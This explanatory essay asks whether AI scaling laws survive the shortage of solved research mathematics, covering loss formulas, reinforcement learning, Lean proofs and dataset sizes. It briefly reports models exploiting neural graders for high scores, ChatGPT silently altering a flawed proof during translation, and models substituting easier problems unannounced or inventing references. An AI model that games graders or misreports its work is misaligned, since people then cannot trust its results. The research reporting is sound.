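# Data scarcity in advanced mathematics and whether AI scaling laws survive it

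## The argument that advanced mathematics has too little data to scale

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word or symbol across a very large body of text. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as developers give it more text, more computing power and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law, and AI companies use scaling laws to plan models that cost too much to train twice. Mathematics is a natural place to ask how far this improvement continues, because its problems range from school exercises to questions that nobody has answered.

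*Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, a December 2024 position paper by Yang, Poesia and colleagues, gives a reason to think that scaling alone is not enough for research mathematics. Language models gain most when developers increase training data along with model size. For a new research problem, however, nobody can find solutions to similar problems on the internet or hire people to write them in bulk. Developers who want a model to do research mathematics therefore cannot get the full gains that the scaling laws describe.

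The argument targets what the paper calls the informal approach, which trains models on mathematics written in ordinary language and notation, as in textbooks and papers. This approach begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. For example, if the corpus contains "The derivative of x² is 2x", the model reads up to "is" and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "2x" more likely. No one has to label the data, because the correct continuation is already in the text.

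Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a smaller, chosen set of problems with correct solutions. One example might be the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with a solution that factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) and gives the roots 2 and 3. The model is trained to reproduce the whole solution, including the steps.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the informal approach with NuminaMath, a model that won a public competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 new problems at high-school level. Its developers started from a model already trained on a large collection of mathematical web pages. They fine-tuned it on 860,000 school and competition problems with solutions, and then on solutions that use Python programs for the arithmetic. Each stage used data that is plentiful for school mathematics because exams, contests and online forums keep producing it. At the end of 2024, the informal approach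 had mostly succeeded only on problems up to the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

Solved examples are scarce in research mathematics, and Yang and colleagues expect them to remain so. They suggest that a field with plenty of solved examples may have little new research left in it. If they are right, digitising more papers would not end the shortage. Their argument assumes that a model needs solved examples resembling the problem it is to solve, which is open to dispute. If skill learned on well-documented problems carries over to undocumented ones, the shortage matters less. The scaling laws do not settle whether skill carries over in this way.

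### What a scaling law predicts

The original scaling laws predict a model's loss. Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Averaged over a long text, the loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text.

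Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss follows a power law in each, with an exponent of −0.076 for the number of parameters and −0.095 for the amount of text. Each doubling of the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and each doubling of the text multiplies it by about 0.94.

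Each of these relations holds only while the other ingredient is plentiful. If developers enlarge the model without adding text, the returns diminish. By the fit of Kaplan and colleagues, a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much text to avoid a penalty. The data argument about mathematics starts from this observation, but another finding from the same experiments counts against the argument. When the researchers tested their models on text of a different kind from the training text, such as books, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on the training kind of text. For everyday text, at least, gains on one kind of writing carried over to another.

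Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation that DeepMind had earlier used for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

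Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the first study's error to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment that the training program makes at each step. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so their figures for shorter runs understated what a model can do with less text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise traces the bias to extrapolation from the early part of training runs, and gives the corrected rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, add that careful tuning of training settings matters more than anything else. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law, and an accurate one emerged only with 256. The correction worsened the outlook for mathematics, since text now counted for as much as model size and a shortage of it limited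 models more than the 2020 figures had implied.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their measurements in one formula, which remains the most widely used form of scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant E, 1.69 in their fit, is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because natural text is never fully predictable. The second term, with A = 406.4, is the loss added by the model's finite size. The third, with B = 410.7, is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

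Because the exponent on D is only 0.28, developers need about 12 times as much text to halve the third term (2^(1/0.28) ≈ 12).

This figure needs a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got different constants, and the Hoffmann team confirmed that its own fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The original constants imply an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla. The new fit gives about 20.

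| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues, new fit |
|---|---|---|
| E (loss of an ideal model) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A (size constant) | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B (data constant) | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| Exponent on N | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Exponent on D | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Extra text needed to halve the data term | about 12 times | about 6.7 times |

With the corrected constants, the data term for Chinchilla is about 0.075 out of a total loss of about 1.97. Halving that term would take more than 9 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion and lower the loss by about 2 per cent.

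The formula also makes the position of Yang and colleagues exact. If the supply of text stops at 5 billion tokens, the low end of the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, the data term is 0.59. Adding parameters shrinks only the parameter term, so the loss stays above 2.41 however large the model is. With 500 billion tokens, the loss stays above 1.93.

This scaling law may not carry over to mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted its constants to a general mixture of web pages, books, news and code. They repeated part of the analysis on code alone and found similar exponents, but they fitted no law to mathematical papers. The law also describes training on each text roughly once, so it can't be used to estimate how much a model gains from training many times on a small stock of research proofs.

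### Proofs without an answer key

Besides scarcity, Yang and colleagues raise the difficulty of checking proofs. A program can grade a school problem by comparing the model's final number with the known answer, but a proof has no final number to compare, and any step in it may be wrong. They note that nearly all AIME problems have numerical answers, while none of the seven Millennium Prize Problems do. Even expert referees can take a long time over a proof and still disagree about it. Language models add to the difficulty by producing false steps that look valid, and attempts to have models check their own work had given mixed results by 2024.

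The two difficulties make each other worse. If a program could tell good proofs from bad ones, a model could generate its own solved examples, and the lack of human-written ones would matter much less.

Where answers are easy to check, reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model without anyone having to write solutions. The model attempts problems, and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an example. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a simple program rewarded an attempt if its final answer matched the known one. The training program then subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the standard deviation. Ignoring a second reward for correct formatting, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25 and the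 standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

This method has two limitations in research. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so the model gets no signal favoring one attempt over another. Problems far beyond the model's reach are therefore useless for training, however many there are. The method also needs a reliable grader. DeepSeek chose fixed rules for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit neural-network graders, getting high scores for poor work.

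Yang and colleagues propose using a formal system as the judge. Formal mathematics is written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. Lean, the best-known tool for this in AI research, is both a programming language and a checker. A person or a model states a theorem, which becomes the goal, and then enters commands called tactics. Each tactic either finishes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones.

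The official tutorial for Lean works through a very small theorem. Given a proof of p (named hp) and a proof of q (named hq), one has to prove "p and q and p". Written out in Lean, the proof takes five commands:

| Command | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | p ∧ q ∧ p |
| apply And.intro | splits the "and" into two parts | p; q ∧ p |
| exact hp | proves p with the given proof | q ∧ p |
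| apply And.intro | splits the remaining "and" | q; p |
| exact hq | proves q with the given proof | p |
| exact hp | proves p with the given proof | none |

If the second command had been "exact hq", Lean would have rejected it, because a proof of q does not prove p. Lean checks a million-line proof in the same mechanical way, so a model in training can try millions of proofs and get a reliable verdict on each without a human grader.

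This remedy is also short of data, because people have written far fewer formal proofs than informal ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and list several ways round it, including generating theorems directly from axioms and transferring skill from programming languages, for which data is abundant. Another is autoformalisation, the automatic translation of existing informal mathematics into a formal language. For example, a correct Lean version of "the sum of two even numbers is even" is "∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)", which means that for all natural numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.

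A careless translation might leave out the condition on n. Lean would still accept the statement as grammatical, but it would be false. Errors of meaning are common. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites the FormalMATH project, in which 60.7 per cent of the grammatically valid Lean statements failed a later check on whether they meant the same as the original.

Proofs can also change when they are translated into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked it to write that proof in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, so Lean accepted a valid proof of the claim even though the written proof was wrong.

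How much a mistranslation matters depends on the purpose. Checking whether a particular paper is right needs a faithful translation, but producing training material often doesn't, because a model can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. Several systems made use of this by attempting both.

Expert iteration uses computing power and a proof checker to turn unproved statements into training data. A model might start with 1,000 formal statements and no proofs, and in the first round prove 100 of them in a form that Lean accepts. After developers fine-tune it on those 100 proofs, the model tries the other 900 statements and proves perhaps 80 more, which are added to the training set for the next round. In the systems that Yang and colleagues reviewed, however, the gains tended to shrink after a few rounds. The loop also needs a supply of statements at a suitable level of difficulty.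 In research areas, where people have posed few such problems, Yang and colleagues expected that models would have to come up with their own conjectures to prove.

Others thought mathematics was better placed than most fields to make up for a shortage of human-written data. *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem* (Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer, 2025) raises a similar concern about scaling in general, because most scaling laws assume an endless supply of good data, and good human-written data is finite. But it singles out mathematics and programming as fields where synthetic data (training examples that a program or a model produces) can fill some of the gap, because a machine can check it, which is not the case for fact-checking the news.

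### Three things "scaling laws apply" can mean

Much of the disagreement about scaling in mathematics comes from using "scaling law" for three different relationships. The first, described by the formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann, is between prediction error and the amount of text. The second is between a model's score on actual problems and the amount of its training data, which may or may not be predictable. The third is between that score and computing power, used either for RL or while the model works on a problem (test-time compute).

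A model can get better at predicting mathematical text without solving more problems. Much of a written proof consists of standard phrases, notation and routine algebra, and a model that predicts these better has a lower loss whether or not it can find the proof's key idea. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 per cent) where the score improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, stayed flat or got worse. Small changes in set-up also altered the pattern. For example, scores on one common-sense quiz followed an erratic curve in one study and a smooth one in another.

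These were general tests of language understanding and knowledge, so we cannot assume the 39 per cent figure holds for research mathematics. On the other side, Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper cited other researchers' finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, provided they were trained on the same data. The two results are compatible, because models with equal loss can have equal skill even when nobody can predict what skill the next drop in loss will bring. But developers who want a better mathematical model usually change the mixture of data by adding more mathematics, and comparing losses is then much less informative.

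Scores can also rise while the stock of human text stays the same. DeepSeek applied RL to a pretrained model without any fine-tuning on human solutions, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The new training text came from the model itself, which made more than five million attempts over 10,400 steps of 512 each.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had already shown a smooth curve of this kind for o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose steadily with the computing power used for RL and with the computing power used on each problem. On the 2024 contest, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, 83 per cent when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring program picked from 1,000. OpenAI added that the limits on this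 scaling differ substantially from those on pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) later fitted such results with S-shaped curves, which eventually level off.

Yang and colleagues knew about o1 when they wrote, and they called the value of this approach for advanced mathematics an open question. By October 2026, OpenAI had an AI-generated proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, with its main theorem confirmed in Lean.

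No one could have predicted such a result from the DeepSeek curve or the o1 curve. Both measure performance on contest problems whose answer is a single number, and DeepSeek's training needed the correct answers in advance. Drawing the same curve for research problems requires problems that the model solves at least some of the time and a way to check whether a proof is correct.

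## How much solved mathematics exists, and why research problems have so little

Developers can pretrain a model on hundreds of billions of tokens of mathematical text. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, although mathematics makes up less than 1 per cent of the archive. In *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), Nvidia researchers extracted 133 billion tokens from 229.5 million Common Crawl pages. MegaMath, another open corpus from 2025, contains 371 billion tokens (*DataOrchestra*, 2026). About 279 billion of these come from web pages and 28 billion from code, according to *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a language model trained partly on MegaMath. Most of the rest is synthetic.

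OpenWebMath, a widely used 2023 corpus from the same archive, had only 14.7 billion tokens. Later teams got much more from the archive by recognising more mathematical pages and preserving equations that ordinary text extraction destroys. They can't repeat a gain of this size many times, because the web has a limited number of pages about mathematics.

Developers have therefore turned to text that models write or rewrite. *UltraData-Math* (2026) offers 170.5 billion tokens of web text, about a fifth of which passed a quality filter, and another 88 billion tokens that models rewrote in other formats. *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a model trained only on mathematics, describes a mixture of 346 billion tokens, of which only about 73 billion come from original web pages. The rest are questions with answers, synthetic textbooks and lecture notes, and machine rewrites of web pages.

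These corpora are small by the standard of the scaling laws. Under the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, MegaMath's 371 billion tokens are enough to train a model with about 19 billion parameters, whereas Chinchilla had 70 billion.

### Research papers and formal proofs

Research papers provide far less text than web pages. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, counted more than 690,000 mathematics papers on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. If the average paper has 20,000 tokens, they total about 14 billion, a twentieth as many as MegaMath's web pages contain.

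The number of papers is growing quickly. *Article statistics for 2024*, arXiv's own tally, lists 43,442 new mathematics papers for that year and 8,634 more filed mainly under other subjects. Contaldi (2026) found that monthly submissions in mathematics, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. About two-thirds of the increase came from more authors rather than from a few people posting many papers. Contaldi links the surge to AI systems that can work on long tasks with little supervision, because it followed a cluster of such releases in late 2025 and was strongest in fields that consist mainly of reasoning and writing. He counted only submissions, so his data don't measure how much of the work AI did. In October 2026, arXiv began to limit each person to two new papers a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and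 machine-written papers. The number of good research proofs has probably grown less than the number of papers.

Formal proofs are scarcer still. Yang and colleagues cite the Proof Pile, a dataset of 500 megabytes of proofs from six formal languages. At three or four characters per token, that is roughly 150 million tokens. Lean's main library, mathlib, had 161,483 theorems when they wrote in December 2024. By September 2026 it had more than 285,000, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). Software generated many of these entries, as Rothgang points out in *Introduction to Mathlib*, and only 770 people have contributed to the library. Single projects can now add a great deal, though. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a Lean development of more than 994,000 lines, drawn from books and papers on the classification of finite simple groups. Mathlib had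 1.9 million lines in 2025. AI systems have also begun to write formal proofs of research problems.

*TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the research literature has a formal counterpart. The team collected 11.7 million theorem-like statements from mathematics papers on arXiv and 388,105 definitions and theorems from 25 Lean projects. For each Lean item, they found the most similar statement in a paper and used a language model to judge whether the two expressed the same result. The model confirmed 47,952 matches, about one Lean item in eight and 0.4 per cent of the arXiv statements. The true overlap is larger, because papers restate well-known theorems many times and the method kept only one match per Lean item. Even so, Lean covers foundational and university material best, so formal proofs give a model little training data from current research.

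### Problems with solutions

Fine-tuning requires problems with solutions, and the supply of these falls much more steeply between school and research. NuminaMath has 860,000 school and competition problems, some collected from exams and websites and others synthetic. Larger sets contain a greater share of machine-generated problems. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, list one with 14 million questions and answers, all generated from the 8,500 school word problems in GSM8K and the 12,500 competition problems in MATH. That is an average of more than 600 for each original problem.

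Hard problems are scarcer even at this level. He, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepMath-103K* that reinforcement learning is held back by a lack of problems that are difficult, automatically checkable and absent from the usual tests. Their collection has about 103,000 such problems.

For university mathematics, Fang and colleagues built a set called TOME-Math from 2,118 textbooks. Language models found the theorems, lemmas and proofs in each chapter and turned them into 205,861 questions with answers. Another model then searched the printed proofs for missing steps. For example, a book might state that n is even because n² is even, without proving that this follows. The model would then write a question asking for a proof that n is even whenever n² is, along with the answer. This added 174,431 questions, for a total of 380,292.

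The largest open collection of research-level problems, *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It contains 14,056 problems from papers, websites and workshop notes, and only 1,171 of them (8 per cent) have a known full solution.

| Material | Amount | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| **Running text** | | |
| Mathematical web pages (MegaMath) | 279 billion tokens | |
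| Mathematics papers on arXiv (estimate) | 14 billion tokens | 20 times smaller |
| Formal proofs in six languages (estimate) | 0.15 billion tokens | about 90 times smaller |
| **Problems with solutions** | | |
| School and competition (NuminaMath) | 860,000 | |
| University (TOME-Math) | 380,292 | 2.3 times smaller |
| Research (ResearchMath-14K, solved problems only) | 1,171 | 325 times smaller |

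The last row overstates the shortage because Son and colleagues searched mainly for lists of open problems, and so found few solved ones. Mathematicians have proved far more than 1,171 research results. Kurgan and colleagues found 11.7 million statements on arXiv, more than 13 times the number of problems in NuminaMath, though many may be minor lemmas or repeats. Most of the statements have proofs, but few are written as a problem and solution that a model can train on.

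### Why research proofs make poor training examples

Textbook authors can make a new quadratic equation by changing the numbers in an old one, and thousands have done so. A research theorem usually gets one proof, which other mathematicians then cite instead of writing their own. A model therefore trains on one example of the theorem, compared with thousands of near-copies of a school problem.

Few people work on any given topic, either. Son and colleagues had a model label each of their 14,056 problems by research topic, and it used 11,611 different labels. Most labels therefore cover only one or two problems, though the model may split topics more finely than a mathematician would.

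The proofs that models train on are themselves incomplete. Kurgan and colleagues note that authors often cite a whole paper rather than the exact lemma they need, partly because they expect expert readers to know the background. Textbooks also leave out steps, even though they are written for learners. In the textbook project, the models proposed 918,235 missing steps, of which 174,431 passed quality control, almost one for every printed proof.

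Textbooks and papers also usually leave out how the author found the proof. While searching for one, a mathematician guesses at intermediate statements, looks for counterexamples and compares the problem with similar theorems. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, argue that datasets record results and ignore this process. They knew of no dataset that described it. Students who saw only finished proofs would miss it too, but they can also watch a supervisor try things that fail.

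Finally, a statement in a paper is often not a self-contained question. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Matlas*, extracted 8.07 million statements from textbooks and from journal papers going back to 1826, and observed that many are hard to interpret without earlier definitions and theorems. The problems that Son and colleagues first extracted averaged 290 characters, which rose to 1,192 after a model filled in the missing definitions and assumptions. In a sample of 500, a model judged 67 per cent of the short versions self-contained, compared with 94 per cent of the long ones.

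### Whether techniques are scarce too

Yang and colleagues suggest that a field with plenty of solved examples may have little new research left, which looks wrong for whole branches of mathematics but more plausible for narrow specialisms. Mathematical analysis is one of the six subjects with the largest usable textbook collections in the work of Fang and colleagues. Yet analysis, grouped with differential equations and dynamics, is also the largest category in ResearchMath-14K, with 22.7 per cent of its mostly unsolved problems. In a narrow specialism, a topic with a hundred similar solved problems probably has only routine cases left.

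Old techniques may solve a new problem even where similar solved problems are scarce. Proofs rely heavily on earlier work. Kurgan and colleagues traced 5.23 million explicit references from one mathematical statement to another result or paper, and 1.92 million of them (37 per cent) point outside the paper in which they appear.

*Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 860 examples of such borrowing from the proofs of 631 papers. In each, the author got past a difficult step by citing a result from elsewhere. In one example from algebraic K-theory, a branch of abstract algebra, the author needs to know that local pieces of a certain group fit together, and cites a 1983 paper that proves it. The key tool for a new result can therefore be decades old. The collection can't be used to estimate how common such steps are, because the researchers went looking for them.

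Language models were bad at finding the published theorems that a proof needs. Lyu and colleagues gave them the setting of the paper and the lines of proof just before the citation, and accepted any published theorem that would fill the gap. The best model succeeded on 7 per cent of 200 test gaps. Models often found a real theorem whose conditions did not fit the proof. All of them had to use the same fixed search tool, so a system that can browse freely and read whole papers might do better.

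Mathematicians also have trouble finding out whether a result is already known. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, 2.5 per cent of which were withdrawn for this reason. AI systems have produced solutions to some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that turned out to have been solved in print decades earlier. When professional mathematicians described 111 theorems from memory, a purpose-built search engine listed the right one among its first 20 results 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 20 per cent for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search.

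Supplying the relevant material to a model doesn't solve the problem either. Fang and colleagues gave 300 proof exercises from university textbooks to a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned. It solved 13.3 per cent without help and 17.4 per cent when it could read related propositions and filled-in steps from the same book. Stronger models would surely make better use of such material, but examples of someone choosing the right technique and adapting it to a new problem still seem much scarcer than the techniques themselves. Some proofs also need a technique that nobody has published.

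### What it costs to have experts write problems

Developers could pay experts to write more problems, but existing expert-written sets get much smaller as the level rises. GSM8K, written by people for OpenAI, has 8,500 school problems. At the research level, Son and colleagues list FrontierMath with 300 problems, Soohak with 439 and Riemann-Bench with 25, all intended for testing models, not training them. MATH has 12,500 problems because they could be collected from existing competitions.

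The price of such data is harder to establish. Abdurasulov and Erkinov (2026), in *A Mathematical Forum Platform for Collaborative Problem Solving and Dataset Generation*, describe writing it by hand as expensive and slow, and say that GSM8K took substantial expert effort, but they give no figures. For the much easier task of reviewing a problem's wording, Son and colleagues paid four doctoral students in mathematics $26 per review, or $3,588 for 138 reviews. At that rate, reviewing all 14,056 problems would cost about $365,000, and reviewing a collection the size of NuminaMath would cost more than $22 million. Writing and solving a research problem takes far longer than checking whether its statement is clear.

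Machine processing is far cheaper. Alexander and colleagues spent about $6,000 to have a language model summarise 9.2 million theorems and to make the summaries searchable, which is less than a tenth of a cent per theorem. A one-sentence summary is not an expert review, but the difference in cost explains why most recent projects try to extract problems from existing papers.

Reviewers' expertise is a constraint, as is money. Son and colleagues offered each student about 1,000 problems and asked them to pick those they knew enough about to review. Each student reviewed about 35 on average. They may have stopped when they had earned enough, but a doctoral student in topology can't judge most problems in other fields, so a collection that covers all of mathematics needs reviewers from every field.

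### Extracting problems from papers

Mathematicians have long published lists of questions they can't answer, in surveys, at workshops and on websites. Son and colleagues used AI agents to collect these from 1,233 documents. One agent read each document, copied out every open problem and rewrote it with the definitions needed to understand it. A second agent reread the source, filled in what was still missing, and searched up to ten later papers to check whether anyone had solved the problem. This produced 20,835 problems. The team removed about a third as near-duplicates, because different lists often include the same question.

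The student reviewers gave the questions the top score on all five measures of clarity in 83 per cent of their reviews, and reported a serious mathematical defect in under 4 per cent. But they had chosen problems they were familiar with, and problems in unfamiliar areas may contain errors that only a specialist would notice.

Another approach is to extract questions with known answers from newly proved theorems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena evaluation project builds a new set of questions each month from the previous month's arXiv papers, to test models on work they are unlikely to have seen in training. In the original procedure, the team also used a language model to find and exclude papers that mentioned the use of AI, to avoid papers by non-experts that might contain errors. Such filters will probably become more important given the surge in submissions that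 Contaldi measured. The main set consists of questions with short answers, such as a number or formula, so it does not include the proofs that make up most of research mathematics.

Son and colleagues wanted worked solutions for training, but most of their problems had none, so they had two open models write 220,000 attempts. Two stronger models graded 1,000 of these and judged 3.7 and 4.3 per cent correct. The same graders accepted 78 and 92 per cent for a comparison set that draws on contest and question-and-answer forums. The low rate on research problems is unsurprising, because 59 per cent of them are unsolved and the two open models were far from the strongest available in 2026.

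The researchers also read 100 attempts themselves. In 25 of them, the model made no serious attempt at the problem. It usually listed some references and declared the problem open, but in four cases it replaced the problem with an easier or related one without saying so. In a test on 500 problems, a prompt that told a model to make a serious attempt and point out any unresolved steps reduced non-attempts from 22 per cent to none, and answers with invented references from 38 to 7 per cent. Son and colleagues removed attempts that gave up or relied on suspicious claims and citations, and trained on the rest. They did not try to keep only the correct solutions, because proofs at this level are hard to check reliably.

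## Training on written mathematics, by people and by models

Researchers forecast before 2024 that scaling would not be enough for mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 5,000 kept for testing. The best score by a language model was 6.9 per cent, whereas a university student who disliked mathematics got 8 out of 20 sample problems right.

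Scores also rose slowly with model size. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, scored 5.4 per cent with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. Making the model 15 times larger raised the score by 1.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a score of 40 per cent would take another 26 tenfold increases, to about 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this figure, called it impractical, and concluded that progress on MATH would need new algorithms.

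### How later models beat the forecast

A version of Google's Minerva model with 62.5 billion parameters scored above 40 per cent on the MATH benchmark. Google started from PaLM, a general language model it had already trained in three sizes, and continued the training on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and arXiv papers, cleaned so that the formulas stayed intact (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*).

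The researchers also changed how Minerva answered. Each prompt included four problems with worked solutions, so the model wrote out its own steps before giving an answer. They had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers tend to differ, while correct answers agree.

Two years later, DeepSeek reached a similar score with a much smaller model. For *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, three times as much text as Minerva had. They trained a small program to recognise mathematical pages, added more examples from the websites it found and trained it again. They stopped after the fourth round, because 98 per cent of the pages had already turned up in the third. Their model had 7 billion parameters and scored 36.2 per cent after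 pretraining, 46.8 per cent after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and 51.7 per cent after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Parameters | Added mathematical text | MATH score, one answer | MATH score, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2021) | 1.5 billion | 23 gigabytes of exercises | 6.9% | |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | none | 8.8% | |
| Minerva (2022) | 8.6 billion | 38.5 billion tokens | 14.1% | 25.4% |
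| Minerva (2022) | 62.5 billion | 38.5 billion tokens | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva (2022) | 540 billion | 38.5 billion tokens | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeekMath after RL (2024) | 7 billion | 120 billion tokens | 51.7% | 60.9% |

MATH is now too easy to be a useful test of strong models. *ScaleDiff* (Pei, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with about 8 billion parameters, scored 96.8 per cent on MATH-500, a widely used sample of 500 MATH test problems.

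The 2021 forecast was wrong because it varied only the number of parameters. It assumed the same training text, a single attempt at each problem and answers without written steps. Writing out steps had lowered GPT-2's score from 6.9 to 5.3 per cent, probably because early mistakes spoiled the rest of the solution, but it became the standard method for models that knew more mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already found evidence that training on the right text can make up for having far fewer parameters. They pretrained GPT-2 on over 100,000 exercises from the teaching website Khan Academy and about 5 million generated by a program. The smallest GPT-2 trained this way scored slightly higher than a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger and had not seen the exercises. The same happened on a larger scale with Minerva, whose smallest version beat the largest PaLM.

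Developers beat the forecast largely by finding more written mathematics at the level of the test. Yang and colleagues say developers can't do this for research mathematics, so the forecast's failure doesn't refute their argument that data is the constraint.

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two collections made up mostly or wholly of arXiv papers. Its score on MATH fell from 12.5 per cent to 11.5 per cent with one and 11.1 per cent with the other. It also got worse at writing formal proofs of competition problems. The researchers warn that they did not try larger models or mixing the papers with other text, and school problems may be a poor test of what a model learns from research papers. Still, the result fits the view that finished papers make poor training examples, at least for small models.

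### Training on the same text more than once

When text runs out, developers can train on it again. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) observes that the web grows roughly linearly while computing power grows exponentially. Minerva's developers were already reusing data, and by the token counts they published, the smallest model went through its mathematical text about four times.

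One pass through the training text is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the value of extra epochs by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on web text. Up to four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. A model trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Further epochs still helped, but after about 16 the gains faded quickly.

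They summed this up in a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and D′ is the equivalent amount of new text. The constant 15 comes from their measurements. With four epochs, R is 3 and D′ is about 3.7 times U, close to the 4 times U that new text would give. With 16 epochs, D′ is about 10.5 times U. D′ never exceeds 16 times U, however many times a model reads the text.

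The mathematics papers on arXiv come to an estimated 14 billion tokens. Training on them repeatedly could be at most about as useful as training on 16 times as much new text, or 224 billion tokens. Under the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, that would shrink the data term of the loss by a factor of about 2.8, a gain developers can make only once.

Newer measurements suggest that large models benefit less from repeated text than earlier work indicated. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with new text and found that a second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as new text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of new text after four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

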